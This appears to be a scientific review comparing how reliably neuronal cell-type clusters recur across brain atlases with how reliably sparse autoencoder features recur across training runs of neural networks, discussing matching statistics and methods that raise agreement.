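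The d′ between basket cells and axo-axonic cells, two well-known kinds of interneuron, was 7.2. It was 3.1 between two clusters of another kind of interneuron, and 1.5 between ivy cells and a group of neurogliaform cells, whose scores together formed a single peak. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best possible boundary would misclassify about 0.02% of cells when d′ is 7.2, 6% when it is 3.1 and 23% when it is 1.5. Two such groups of equal size produce separate peaks only when d′ exceeds 2.

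*An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* also notes that clustering can't reliably recover two groups whose distributions overlap so much that they form a single peak. The study found that the shapes of excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex mostly form a continuum, with a few fairly distinct clusters in the deeper layers. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* found no clear groups in how such neurons respond to images, even though its method encouraged a model to sort them into clusters.

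Arbitrary boundaries lower the scores that researchers use to match clusters. Suppose two laboratories each cut the same gradient into equal pieces, and cells are ranked by their distance from the middle of the reference cluster. If the boundaries coincide, the best-vs-next score is 1. If they differ by a quarter of a piece, it is 0.88, and if they differ by half a piece, it is 0.5. With random shifts, the average is about 0.83. Scores between the two whole-brain atlases averaged only about 0.6, so shifted boundaries along simple gradients would not fully explain their disagreement. Noise, or variation in several directions, would also have to contribute.

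#### Evidence from the shape and activity of neurons

A gradient in gene expression might be an artefact of RNA measurements, so it is useful to check it against other properties of the same cells. In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) used Patch-seq, which records a neuron's electrical activity before extracting its RNA and can also reveal its shape. They assigned 1,227 neurons to 77 of the 90 neuronal types in the motor cortex atlas.

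The broad subclasses mostly differed clearly in electrical behaviour and shape, but the types within a subclass often blended into one another. Across 200 pairs of types from the same subclass, the difference in gene expression correlated at 0.60 with the difference in electrical behaviour.

That correlation alone doesn't prove continuity, because closely related discrete types could also behave similarly. Variation within single types is better evidence. In one type of interneuron, the cells with the weakest rebound after an electrical stimulus were the closest in gene expression to a neighbouring type with weak rebounds. Scala and colleagues liken the tree of cell types to a banana tree, whose leaves are big and few, and contrast it with the many small leaves of an olive tree. They caution that technical problems or a neuron's exact location may account for some of the variation.

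#### The case for discrete types

Researchers who defend discrete types generally accept that gradients exist but argue that some types are sharply distinct. Their usual example is chandelier cells, the axo-axonic cells of the cortex. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* describes them as highly distinct in gene expression and other properties, and Scala and colleagues also found them electrically uniform.

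Another reply is that gradients show where to stop dividing cells into types. Zeng and Sanes propose that biologists define types by discontinuous variation in several properties, within a hierarchy. *A Mammalian enhancer trap resource for discovering and manipulating neuronal cell types* similarly describes "atomic" types as the final branches of a tree, reached when no further discontinuities remain. By this standard, the ivy and neurogliaform clusters with a d′ of 1.5 would belong to one type, and failing to reproduce the boundary between them would not be evidence against discrete types.

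Some gradients may also reflect a cell's current activity instead of its type. Harris and colleagues found a gradient across many types of interneuron. In one group of neurons from the visual cortex, the genes that followed this gradient also tended to change after exposure to light, but the correlation was only 0.26. The gradient also matched where the cells' axons connect, which is unlikely to change much in adulthood, so temporary activity is probably only part of the explanation.

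*A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* describes classes and subclasses as categorically distinct across several kinds of measurement, but many boundaries between the finest clusters are ambiguous and depend on the kind of measurement used. The community classification recommends defining cell types probabilistically, which would allow a cell near a boundary to belong partly to both types. Two laboratories could then agree about such a cell even if their software labeled it differently.

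## Whether recurrence shows that a unit is real

Researchers measure recurrence largely because they hope it will show which units are real. A cluster is real in this sense if it corresponds to a kind of cell that exists however anyone sorts the data. A feature is real if it corresponds to something the network represents or uses, and isn't just a by-product of training an SAE. The usual argument has two premises:

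1. If a unit is real, independent attempts should find it.
2. Independent attempts have found this unit.

The conclusion is that the unit is probably real. This doesn't follow yet, because unreal units might also turn up repeatedly. The argument needs a third premise, that an unreal unit would probably not have recurred. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it:

odds after a match = odds before × (chance of a match if real) / (chance of a match if not).

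Suppose a researcher thinks a feature is as likely to be real as not, and real features have an 80% chance of recurring in a second attempt while unreal ones have a 10% chance. If the feature recurs, the probability that it is real rises from 50% to 89%. But if the two attempts share something that gives unreal features a 60% chance of recurring, the probability rises only to 57%.

The converse argument, that a unit is probably not real if it fails to recur, depends on the same numbers. With the original chances, a failed match lowers the probability that the unit is real to 18%. If the second attempt could have found only half of the real features, a failed match lowers it only to 36%.

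### Real features that fail to recur

A small sample or dictionary can miss real units, but features can also fail to recur because the dictionary is too large. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, built artificial data from 80 known features, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 160 features each. They compared dictionaries by the average absolute cosine of the best one-to-one matching. The SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other.

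An SAE with spare features can learn several acceptable versions of one true feature, and different runs learn different versions. The score against the true features covers only the 80 learned features that fit best, while the score between runs covers all 160. If the errors of the best 80 are independent, those features should agree between runs at about 0.95², or 0.90. The other 80 would then average about 0.64. Many of these could fall below a threshold of 0.7 even though the SAE has recovered every true feature well.

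When the team instead trained SAEs with 80 features on data with 800 true features, both scores were low (0.75 and 0.60). Poor agreement between runs can therefore mean that a dictionary is too large or too small, but only one that is too small misses many of the true features.

The same study provides some of the best support for the first premise. In a smaller test, the researchers matched both the number of SAE features (16) and the number of active features to the data, though nobody knows these numbers for real networks. The TopK SAEs scored about 0.97 against the true features, and agreement between runs rose along with accuracy during training.

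### Matches with a shared cause

The second premise requires the attempts to be independent. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) found good matches between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but the SAEs they compared may not have been independent, because Paulo and Belrose later learned that all of them had started from the same random seed.

A shared seed can create matches between SAEs trained on neighbouring layers, because feature 500 in one SAE starts with the same direction as feature 500 in the next. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, since each layer adds its output to a running total. If training moves both features only a little, or moves them the same way, they will still be close afterwards.

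Paulo and Belrose don't report a rerun with different seeds, and some of the matched features may well represent the same concept in both layers. A simple check is to count the matched features that have the same position number in both dictionaries, like the two pairs in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. Two unrelated orderings agree in one position on average, however long the lists are, so hundreds of agreements would suggest that the matches come from the starting weights.

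Cell studies can also agree because they use the same software, adopt each other's labels or belong to the same project. Two laboratories that divide the same gradient with the same software may put the boundary in similar places. The two whole-mouse-brain atlases came from the US National Institutes of Health's cell census. Evan Macosko, who led the Broad Institute's team, said in The Transmitter's *Landmark atlases flag 5,000 cell types across mouse brain* that the groups had reached similar conclusions despite their different methods. But French and colleagues later found reciprocal partners for only about 40% of the clusters.

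### The misplaced Pax6 neurons

Researchers can misidentify cells even when the same cells appear in every dataset. Werner and colleagues investigated such a case among interneurons. Most cortical interneurons come from two temporary structures in the embryonic brain, the medial and caudal ganglionic eminences (MGE and CGE). Primate atlases list a CGE subclass named Pax6, after a gene, but mouse atlases do not, although they are more detailed. Either the mouse lacks these cells, or its atlases list them under other names.

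The team compared each replicable mouse cluster with the nine primate subclasses, using best-vs-next scores. Nearly all the mouse clusters labelled Sncg matched the primate Pax6 subclass, as did some labelled Lamp5 or Vip. The mouse clusters that best matched the primate Sncg subclass were mostly labelled Vip.

Relying on single marker genes had obscured this grouping, because in mice each gene identifies only part of it. *Pax6* is active mainly in the former Lamp5 clusters, while *Sncg* marks the former Sncg clusters. The mouse data also support the new grouping, because the reassigned Vip and Lamp5 clusters resemble each other more than they resemble the other Vip and Lamp5 clusters.

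The old Sncg label appeared in successive mouse atlases. This was good evidence that the cells exist, but not that they correspond to the primate cells of the same name or that the group's boundary was right. Repeated labels are especially weak evidence because researchers often carry them over from older datasets.

The reassignment is limited because it takes the primate subclasses as the standard. The team also left out mouse clusters that fell between two subclasses, so the groups look more separate than they would in the full data.

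The primate Sncg subclass also illustrates how a unit can be real without recurring in every dataset. Werner and colleagues clustered two further collections of primate data from scratch and found all nine subclasses in both, including Sncg. But they found no direct counterpart of Sncg in mice, rats or tree shrews, where the closest match is an unusual branch of Vip cells. They suggest that the subclass evolved in primates from such a branch. If so, its absence from mice reflects a real difference between species and isn't evidence against the subclass.

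Features can have wrong labels too. When Song and colleagues matched features between two SAEs of Pythia-160M, a language model rated the similarity of the paired features' explanations at an average of 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant. However, both explanations in a close pair came from the same automated method applied to similar examples, so they could easily contain the same mistake.

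### Convincing explanations from random networks

A clear explanation is not enough to show that a network has learned a feature. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance.

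They had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE and scored each explanation by how well it predicted which highlighted words activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they gave a trained network fresh random noise in place of every word, so a repeated word produced a different input each time. Explanations of the resulting features scored close to chance.

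The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell the two apart in a single-layer network.

Random networks can produce explainable features because they preserve some structure from their input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties of the text and the columns of D are the directions that represent them. A layer with random weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same sparse properties remain for an SAE to find. Real layers are not linear, but in a toy example the structure also survived a small nonlinear network.

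The features did differ in complexity. Those in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well find meaningful features in trained networks, but that the average explanation score can't show it.

A feature can reflect something real about the text without reflecting anything the network has learned. Recurrence may be a better test of learning, since most features from an untrained GPT-2 failed to recur in the control by Gerasimov and colleagues. But two networks trained on the same text may still share a feature just because both preserve the same pattern in that text.

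### Useful features that do not recur

Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, argue instead that features can be informative without recurring. They trained three small networks to solve each of six physics equations, such as the one for how heat spreads. Each network predicts a quantity such as temperature from a position and a time. They then trained three SAEs, each with 512 features, on each network's 128-dimensional activations.

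Only 1% to 2% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.7 in another SAE of the same network. The average cosine was 0.35, not far above the 0.31 that the earlier formula gives for random directions. Loose sparsity may be part of the reason, since an average of 77 to 141 features were active at once, about as many as the activations have dimensions.

Some features nevertheless tracked physical quantities closely. One followed a moving wave with a correlation of 0.83. When Patil and colleagues removed such features from the activations, the network's output changed mostly in a limited region of space and time. On average, 80% of the effect fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% for principal components. They conclude that this localisation is a property of the network and doesn't depend on a particular SAE.

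Their experiments don't establish this. They report that localisation is stable across seeds of the physics networks, but the removal tests used only one SAE per network, so they can't show whether it is stable across SAE seeds. A simpler sparse dictionary localised effects almost as well (34%), and did better for three of the six equations.

The control features are a bigger problem. For each chosen feature, the team removed ten others with similar activation strength. Under the study's definition, a negative difference means the chosen feature had the more concentrated effect. The difference was positive for four of the six equations, so the controls had the more concentrated effects in those cases, yet the team counts positive values as a success.

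Still, the effects could plausibly recur even if the features do not. These networks have a linear output layer, so removing a feature with activation z and decoder vector d changes the output by z(w · d), where w contains the output weights. For five of the six equations the output is a single number, so only one direction in the 128-dimensional space affects it. Two features could point in very different directions and have identical effects if they are active in the same places and have the same component along w. To test this, researchers could pick the feature that best tracks a given quantity in each of the three SAEs and compare the maps of their effects.

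### Location, shape and electrical behaviour

For cells, the most useful additional evidence comes from properties that the clustering did not use. According to *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*, clusters often correspond to types biologists had already defined by shape or physiology. The Allen Institute's team found that clusters across the whole mouse brain tended to occupy particular regions, that some matched known types, and that most seemed to use a single neurotransmitter. Hongkui Zeng, who led the work, told The Transmitter that this made the team believe the approach was working. But Zeng also said that some clusters were entirely new, so there was no known type to compare them with.

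The evidence agrees better at some levels of the taxonomy than at others. Werner and colleagues compared their interneuron groups with a large mouse Patch-seq dataset and with the MERFISH map of the whole mouse brain.

The agreement was good at the broadest level. MGE cells usually sit in deeper layers of the cortex and CGE cells nearer the surface, although most subclasses have exceptions. MGE cells also typically fire faster than CGE cells.

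The subclasses within the CGE group were much harder to distinguish. Judged by electrical behaviour alone, the cells mostly fell along a continuum from Vip to Lamp5, with no clear place for Pax6 or Sncg. Pax6 cells had slightly shorter spikes than other CGE cells. Only two of the recorded cells had moved from Vip to Sncg, too few for a useful comparison. The kinds of cells surrounding each neuron didn't distinguish the subclasses well either.

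In contrast, just 25 highly variable genes separated all five CGE subclasses. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours genes, because gene expression defined the subclasses. The reassigned labels explained slightly more of the electrical variation than the old ones, which weakly supports the new grouping.

Scala and colleagues found clearer differences between subclasses in the motor cortex, but not between the types within each subclass. However, their comparison included both MGE and CGE cells. Spatial evidence extends to finer divisions, since matched clusters from the two whole-brain atlases lie closer together than the next-best matches, although this test is partly circular.

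Given these results, the fine divisions may not be real, or they may be real but have little effect on the properties researchers have measured. Werner and colleagues lean towards the second possibility. They argue that nobody knows whether every true type should have its own location, electrical profile or developmental origin, so a cluster shouldn't have to pass such tests. They propose replicability as the first benchmark instead, ideally across species. If a group of cells has persisted through millions of years of evolution, natural selection has probably maintained it.

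This argument is strong for broad groups like the Pax6 subclass but weaker for exact boundaries, because evolution could preserve a gradient as easily as separate types.

### Intervening on features

Researchers can change a feature directly and observe what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends three tests:

- **Necessity:** does removing the feature remove the concept from the network's responses?
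- **Sufficiency:** does activating only this feature produce the corresponding behaviour?
- **Specificity:** does the feature affect that concept and nothing else?

A real feature can fail the first test if the dictionary contains near-copies of it, as in the artificial data with spare features, because the remaining copies may serve the same function when one is removed. Near-copies might also keep the feature from recurring, so both tests can be wrong for the same reason.

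An effect on the output is, by itself, weak evidence that a feature is real. By the formula for the physics networks, any active feature changes the output unless its direction is exactly perpendicular to the output weights, so even an arbitrary direction would usually have some effect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, partly random SAEs did as well as trained ones at causal editing. The specificity of the effect is a better test, but only if researchers also test random directions or features with similar activations.

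Intervention can show that a direction affects the network's behavior, but several different dictionaries may contain such directions. Intervention therefore can't show that one dictionary is the correct one.

To do the same to cells, neuroscientists would need a way to target a single cluster. When the two mouse atlases first appeared, The Transmitter reported that no one could genetically target specific cell types in the mouse brainstem. Macosko's team proposed short lists of genes for doing so, but when French and colleagues tested the lists, most failed to single out their own cluster.

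### Hypotheses, parts lists and useful decompositions

One cautious view is that clusters are hypotheses for further experiments to test. The Allen Institute's naming scheme, with its "provisional" cell types, fits this view. It proposes tracking clusters between taxonomies much as geneticists track transcripts between versions of a genome, so a later taxonomy can revise an earlier one. Mukamel and Ngai argue that a useful definition of a brain cell type must combine data on molecules, shape, connections and physiology. They propose defining a type by gene regulation that stabilises itself, so that the cell actively maintains its type. Under this definition, a cluster that reflected only a temporary state would not qualify, however often it recurred.

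John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative, has also compared the cell census to a "parts list", according to Caltech. This comparison is more ambitious, since a parts list should be complete and each part should be separate from the others. It works best for coarse groups. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia 'parts'* (2026) describes an atlas of 1.8 million nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets that divides the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, into 61 consensus groups. Those 61 groups from three species are easier to defend as a parts list than 5,322 clusters from a single species.

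Some AI researchers have hoped for an equally complete list of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose quote a 2022 paper whose goal was to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". The main attraction is safety. Finding some features related to honesty isn't enough to show that a model will never lie, because another feature could still make it lie. Only a complete list could rule that out.

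There is some mathematical support for this hope. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem which says that two dictionaries must contain the same features, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct a suitable set of examples perfectly. Each example may use at most k features, and no two different combinations of k features may produce the same activation. For a dictionary of n features, the theorem guarantees that a set of this size is enough:

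k × (number of ways to choose k features from n)².

For 16 features with three active, the guarantee requires 3 × 560², or about 941,000 examples. The team recovered the features from only 50,000, so the guarantee can require more examples than are needed. But for 16,384 features with 64 active, it would require more than 10³⁶⁰ examples, and real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly. The theorem shows that a unique list is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that any existing SAE has found one.

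Paulo and Belrose reject the idea that SAEs find a universal list of a model's features, and call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". The best evidence for this view is that many features missing from other runs are still interpretable, and that larger dictionaries agree less across runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximation among several. Such an approximation is enough for a researcher who wants to find a feature that steers a model or detects a topic, but not for one who wants to show that a model lacks some dangerous feature, because another run might find it.

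Song and colleagues think researchers should prioritize consistency, though they accept that perfect agreement is unlikely. If features recur, researchers can reuse earlier explanations instead of interpreting every new dictionary from scratch. Readers can also trust features from private data more, even though they can't inspect the data. The team agrees with critics that useful features are good enough for exploration, but argues that safety claims need a measured level of stability. Other researchers would rather study circuits, the larger mechanisms that features form together. The team answers that a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change with every run.

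Song and colleagues base their claim that high consistency is achievable on TopK SAEs of Pythia-160M with 16,384 features, where matched features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found for the same network, because one figure is an average and the other is a share above a threshold. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half as large and chose the settings that gave the best agreement. Rare features were much less consistent, with the 127 rarest averaging 0.51 and the 33 most common averaging 0.96. A safety researcher may care most about rare features, such as one that is active only when a model deceives someone.

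A method can also be consistent without finding anything real. Principal component analysis gives the same axes every time on the same data, apart from their signs, but few researchers would call those axes the network's true features. An SAE that always starts from the same seed would be just as consistent. Researchers who choose methods by their agreement between runs therefore also need a separate test of accuracy, such as artificial data with known features or interventions with proper controls.

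## Methods that make inventories agree

Researchers can make inventories agree by pooling the evidence from several datasets or runs into one inventory, or by constraining the method so that separate runs have less freedom to differ. Either approach may uncover agreement that noise had hidden, but it may also produce agreement that has little to do with the cells or the network.

### A consensus taxonomy of the mouse brain

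In October 2025, the Allen Institute released a taxonomy built from its own whole-brain atlas of whole cells and the Broad Institute's whole-brain atlas of nuclei. The Allen Institute applied its own quality checks to both datasets and kept 7,651,713 cells and nuclei, just over 90% of the total.

Clustering the counts directly would tend to separate whole cells from nuclei, so the institute first had to remove the differences between the two datasets, a step called data integration. It used scVI, a neural network that compresses each cell's counts into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the counts from that list and a label for the cell's dataset. Because the label can account for systematic differences between the datasets, the list doesn't have to, so similar cells from the two atlases should get similar lists.

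The institute used the original clusters to draw a more balanced subsample for this step, so that heavily sampled regions and cell types would not dominate. It then placed the remaining cells in the same space. Finally, it applied the iterative clustering procedure from its own atlas, first to all the cells, then within nine neighbourhoods and eight finer groups.

| Level | Allen atlas | Consensus | Increase |
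|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 34 | 43 | 26% |
| Subclasses | 338 | 414 | 22% |
| Supertypes | 1,201 | 1,386 | 15% |
| Clusters | 5,322 | 6,721 | 26% |

The consensus has more clusters than either source, including the Broad atlas, which has 5,030. More cells let the software separate finer groups, and each atlas may contain cells that the other lacks. But scVI may not have removed all of the technical difference between cells and nuclei, in which case one cell type could appear as two clusters, one from each institute. Splitting the same types more finely would not by itself explain the nine extra classes.

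We can't tell from the total of 6,721 clusters how many the two atlases share, because the institute drew new cluster boundaries instead of merging the two lists. If it had merged them, the total would imply 5,322 + 5,030 − 6,721, or 3,631, shared clusters, compared with the 2,009 reciprocal pairs that French and colleagues found. A better check would be to use the public data to count how many of the new clusters contain a reasonable number of cells from both atlases.

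### What the consensus cannot test

The consensus is useful as a shared reference, but like the joint taxonomy of the motor cortex, it can't show whether its sources replicate each other. It also isn't an independent check on the Allen atlas. According to the Allen Institute, it reuses that atlas's cells, quality checks and clustering strategy, and the original clusters influenced the subsample.

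Integration can also hide real differences. Suppose one laboratory sampled only cell type A, whose average expression of some gene is 2, and another sampled only type B, whose average is 6. A simple correction that subtracts each laboratory's average would give both types an average of 0, making them look the same for that gene.

scVI is much more flexible, and it can use thousands of cell groups to learn how nuclei usually differ from whole cells. But if a group of cells looks slightly different in each atlas, gene expression alone may not reveal whether the difference is biological or technical. Too much correction merges real types, and too little splits them. Researchers could measure the first risk by deleting a well-known type from one atlas before integration. The other atlas's cells of that type should then remain separate instead of joining a neighbouring cluster.

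An independent test of the consensus needs a third dataset, from mice in neither atlas, that researchers first cluster on its own. After merging the consensus and the two source taxonomies to a similar number of clusters, they could match the new clusters to each of the three. If pooling improved the boundaries, the consensus should get higher best-vs-next scores than either source.

Two datasets that the institute lists alongside the consensus show how hard these requirements are to meet. An atlas of the ageing mouse brain has about 1.2 million cells and 847 clusters, but its young mice are also in the Allen atlas. Only the 18-month-old mice are new, and a cluster might fail to match because of their age. A taxonomy of the developing visual cortex, with 568,654 cells, is broadly consistent with both source atlases at the subclass level, but the comparison doesn't test finer levels and the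 taxonomy covers only one region.

### Pooling SAE runs

Pooling SAEs is simpler because features from different runs on the same network already lie in the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, pooled the unique features from several seeds and got more stable SAEs that explained as much variance.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) tests two ways of combining eight SAEs. Bagging averages the reconstructions of SAEs that differ only in their starting weights, which is equivalent to placing all eight dictionaries side by side and dividing every activation by eight. Boosting trains each new SAE to reconstruct what the previous ones missed, then adds up the outputs.

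They compared both with a single SAE that had as many features as the whole ensemble. Stability here is the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour in any of four other runs:

| Language model | Measure | One large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Stability | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| | Explained variance | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | Stability | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
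| | Explained variance | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Stability | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |
| | Explained variance | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

Bagging doesn't change the individual SAEs, so it can't have made their features more reproducible. Part of its advantage is that smaller dictionaries usually agree more. Another part comes from the scoring method, which checks four other SAEs for a counterpart to each feature of a large SAE, but 32 for each feature of an ensemble. If a feature has an independent 20% chance of appearing in any one SAE, it has a 59% chance of appearing in at least one of four and a 99.9% chance of appearing in at least one of 32. Two ensembles can still be more useful than two single SAEs, because each misses fewer of the features that appear only occasionally.

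Both bagging and boosting require training eight SAEs, and boosting has to train them one after another. Bagging also collects near-copies of the same feature. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 gender-related features to stop a classifier from using gender to predict people's professions. Bagging did worse than the large SAE for all four pairs of professions, possibly because copies of the removed features remained. Boosting did better than both bagging and the large SAE.

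### Penalising large weights

The simplest constraint is to add the squared size of the SAE's weights to the reconstruction error:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²).

If the decoder vectors have a fixed length of one, as they usually do, the penalty affects only the encoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applied the penalty to TopK SAEs of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 features. Under the strict rule, it raised the share of live features that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

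However, the penalty killed about 90% of the features, leaving only 1,699 alive with 40 active features per activation. The 35% share is therefore about 600 features, compared with fewer than 330 before, so most of the percentage increase comes from the smaller total. The researchers suspect that the penalty mainly selects a better dictionary size, but they did not test this by training ordinary SAEs with about 1,700 features.

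The starting point was also unusually low. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable in ordinary SAEs of nearly the same language model, though they used a looser rule and half as many features.

The penalty did not clearly hurt performance on standard benchmarks, where the regularised SAEs were often among the best. But a language model could explain only 185 of 300 randomly chosen live features, compared with all 300 without the penalty. An SAE with so few live features is also a poor choice for a complete inventory.

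### Building features from the data

An ordinary decoder vector can point in any direction, including directions that the network's activations never take. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every feature to be a weighted average of real activations. Hundreds of millions of activations would be too many to average over, so they first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. Each feature is then

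dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + a small correction,

where the centres c stay fixed and the SAE learns the weights w, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The correction lets a feature move slightly outside the region that averages can reach.

On the image network DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.542 for TopK SAEs to 0.927, while the explained variance of the reconstruction fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

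The features within each dictionary also became more alike. The highest cosine between two features of the same dictionary was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. The study also reports a much lower stable rank of 5.9, a measure of how evenly the features spread over different directions. By the usual definition, this means that a single direction accounts for about 17% of the features' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Unrelated features from two such dictionaries could therefore have a fairly high cosine, so some of the increase may not reflect better matches.

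### Putting features in order

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the dictionary a fixed order. During training, the method calculates the reconstruction error using only the first ℓ features, for many values of ℓ. Feature 1 is always included, but feature 1,000 is included only when ℓ is at least 1,000, so training should put the most useful features first. The older Matryoshka SAE does the same with only a few values of ℓ, which leaves the order within each block of features arbitrary.

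On Gemma-2-2B, ordered SAEs trained with different seeds arranged their features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. They reconstructed activations slightly less well than Matryoshka SAEs, so the study compared versions with similar error. Their early features matched better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their average match over all 4,096 features was worse. The ordering constraint may therefore be most useful to researchers who need only the most important features.

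### Replacing the encoder

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, argue that the encoder causes much of the disagreement. An ordinary SAE calculates a feature's activation in a single step, and training then adjusts the dictionary to suit these rough estimates. The team's method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input x, it searches for the non-negative activations z that minimise

½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

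ConSDL recalculates the nonzero activations without the L1 penalty to undo the shrinkage it causes. It then updates the dictionary and penalises features that are active together and point in similar directions.

The team tested it on two image networks and two language models, with three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. These are the averages after one-to-one matching:

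| Method | Cosine of decoder vectors | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 |

MP-SAE chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. ConSDL barely beat it on decoder vectors but was clearly the best on activations. The team chose settings for ConSDL and ReLU partly by how well the runs agreed, which may have raised both methods' scores slightly.

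ConSDL reconstructed DINOv2 activations about as well as TopK SAEs, but explained up to five percentage points less variance on CLIP, the other image network. With the largest dictionary on Pythia-160M, ConSDL also took ten times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, and 22 times as long to calculate activations after training.

Duplicate features can make a method look more consistent than it is. Without the penalty for similar features, agreement on Pythia-160M was 0.84 instead of 0.81, but about a quarter of the features were near-copies of others. When Choi and colleagues removed the copies, agreement fell to 0.79.

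MP-SAE and iSAE are further cases of features that match in direction but much less in activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even when two runs have identical dictionaries. For example, let

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2.

If d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the activation vector (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2d₃. Both versions use two features and have no error, so TopK SAE training doesn't favor either. Nelson and colleagues designed iSAE to reduce this ambiguity by pushing features that occur together to be nearly perpendicular. In their own tests, iSAE was more stable than TopK and had lower reconstruction error, but in the comparison by Choi and colleagues, its activations agreed less than those of any other method.

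### When every run repeats the same choice

A constraint can also raise agreement by imposing the same arbitrary choice on every run. In the earlier example of a circular concept, requiring the first feature to point at the most common value would fix the rotation, so every run would learn the same three features even though the network might treat all rotations alike.

Archetypal SAEs are open to this objection. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts as the cluster centre with the same index. If the runs share their centres, they all start from the same dictionary, so changing the seed has much less effect than it would for an ordinary SAE.

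Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs from the same starting weights on two different text collections. The order of the features agreed almost perfectly, and the average cosine similarity was 0.8. They suspect that the later features had hardly moved from their starting positions. If so, much of this agreement came from the shared starting weights rather than from the language model.

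Artificial data can help answer the objection that this agreement reflects an arbitrary choice, because such a choice would not usually match the features that generated the data. Wang and colleagues built activations from 100 known features, with five active at a time and some much more common than others. The features learned by ordered SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true features and 0.66 with those from other runs. This is consistent with errors that are independent between runs, since 0.81² is about 0.66.

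Even without the ordering constraint, ordinary SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true features, so they agreed on something other than the true features. The test favours ordered SAEs, because the true features had a clear order of frequency. In a second simulation, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the best alternatives and had a higher reconstruction error.

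Fel and colleagues instead used image collages of four objects, drawn from a known set of 9 to 20, and checked whether single features could indicate which objects were present. The relaxed archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time and TopK SAEs about 82%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty, so the TopK result is less impressive than it looks. The archetypal constraint seems to have helped the SAEs find the real objects, at least when the dictionary had exactly one feature per object.

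In the largest test, Choi and colleagues created 16 artificial datasets with 3,072 to 12,288 true features. Across methods and datasets, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the truth (0.90 for the dictionary and 0.99 for activations). ConSDL recovered the dictionary and activations almost perfectly in most settings. In the hardest setting, its learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true features and 0.91 between runs.

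In that setting, however, MP-SAE runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with each other and 0.19 with the true features. Agreement between runs is a good guide to how well they recover the true features on average, but it can be badly misleading for a particular method.

ConSDL's success also depends on how the team made the artificial data. Each activation was a sparse sum of fixed directions, as the method assumes. When data are sparse and diverse enough to determine a unique dictionary, as in the classical results cited in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a good constraint can help training reach it. Real activations may not meet these conditions, particularly where concepts are curved. Choi and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why ConSDL's runs agree less on real networks than on artificial data.

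Nelson and colleagues defend the more modest claim that agreement between runs is necessary for finding true features. If two runs learn very different dictionaries, at least one must be far from the truth.

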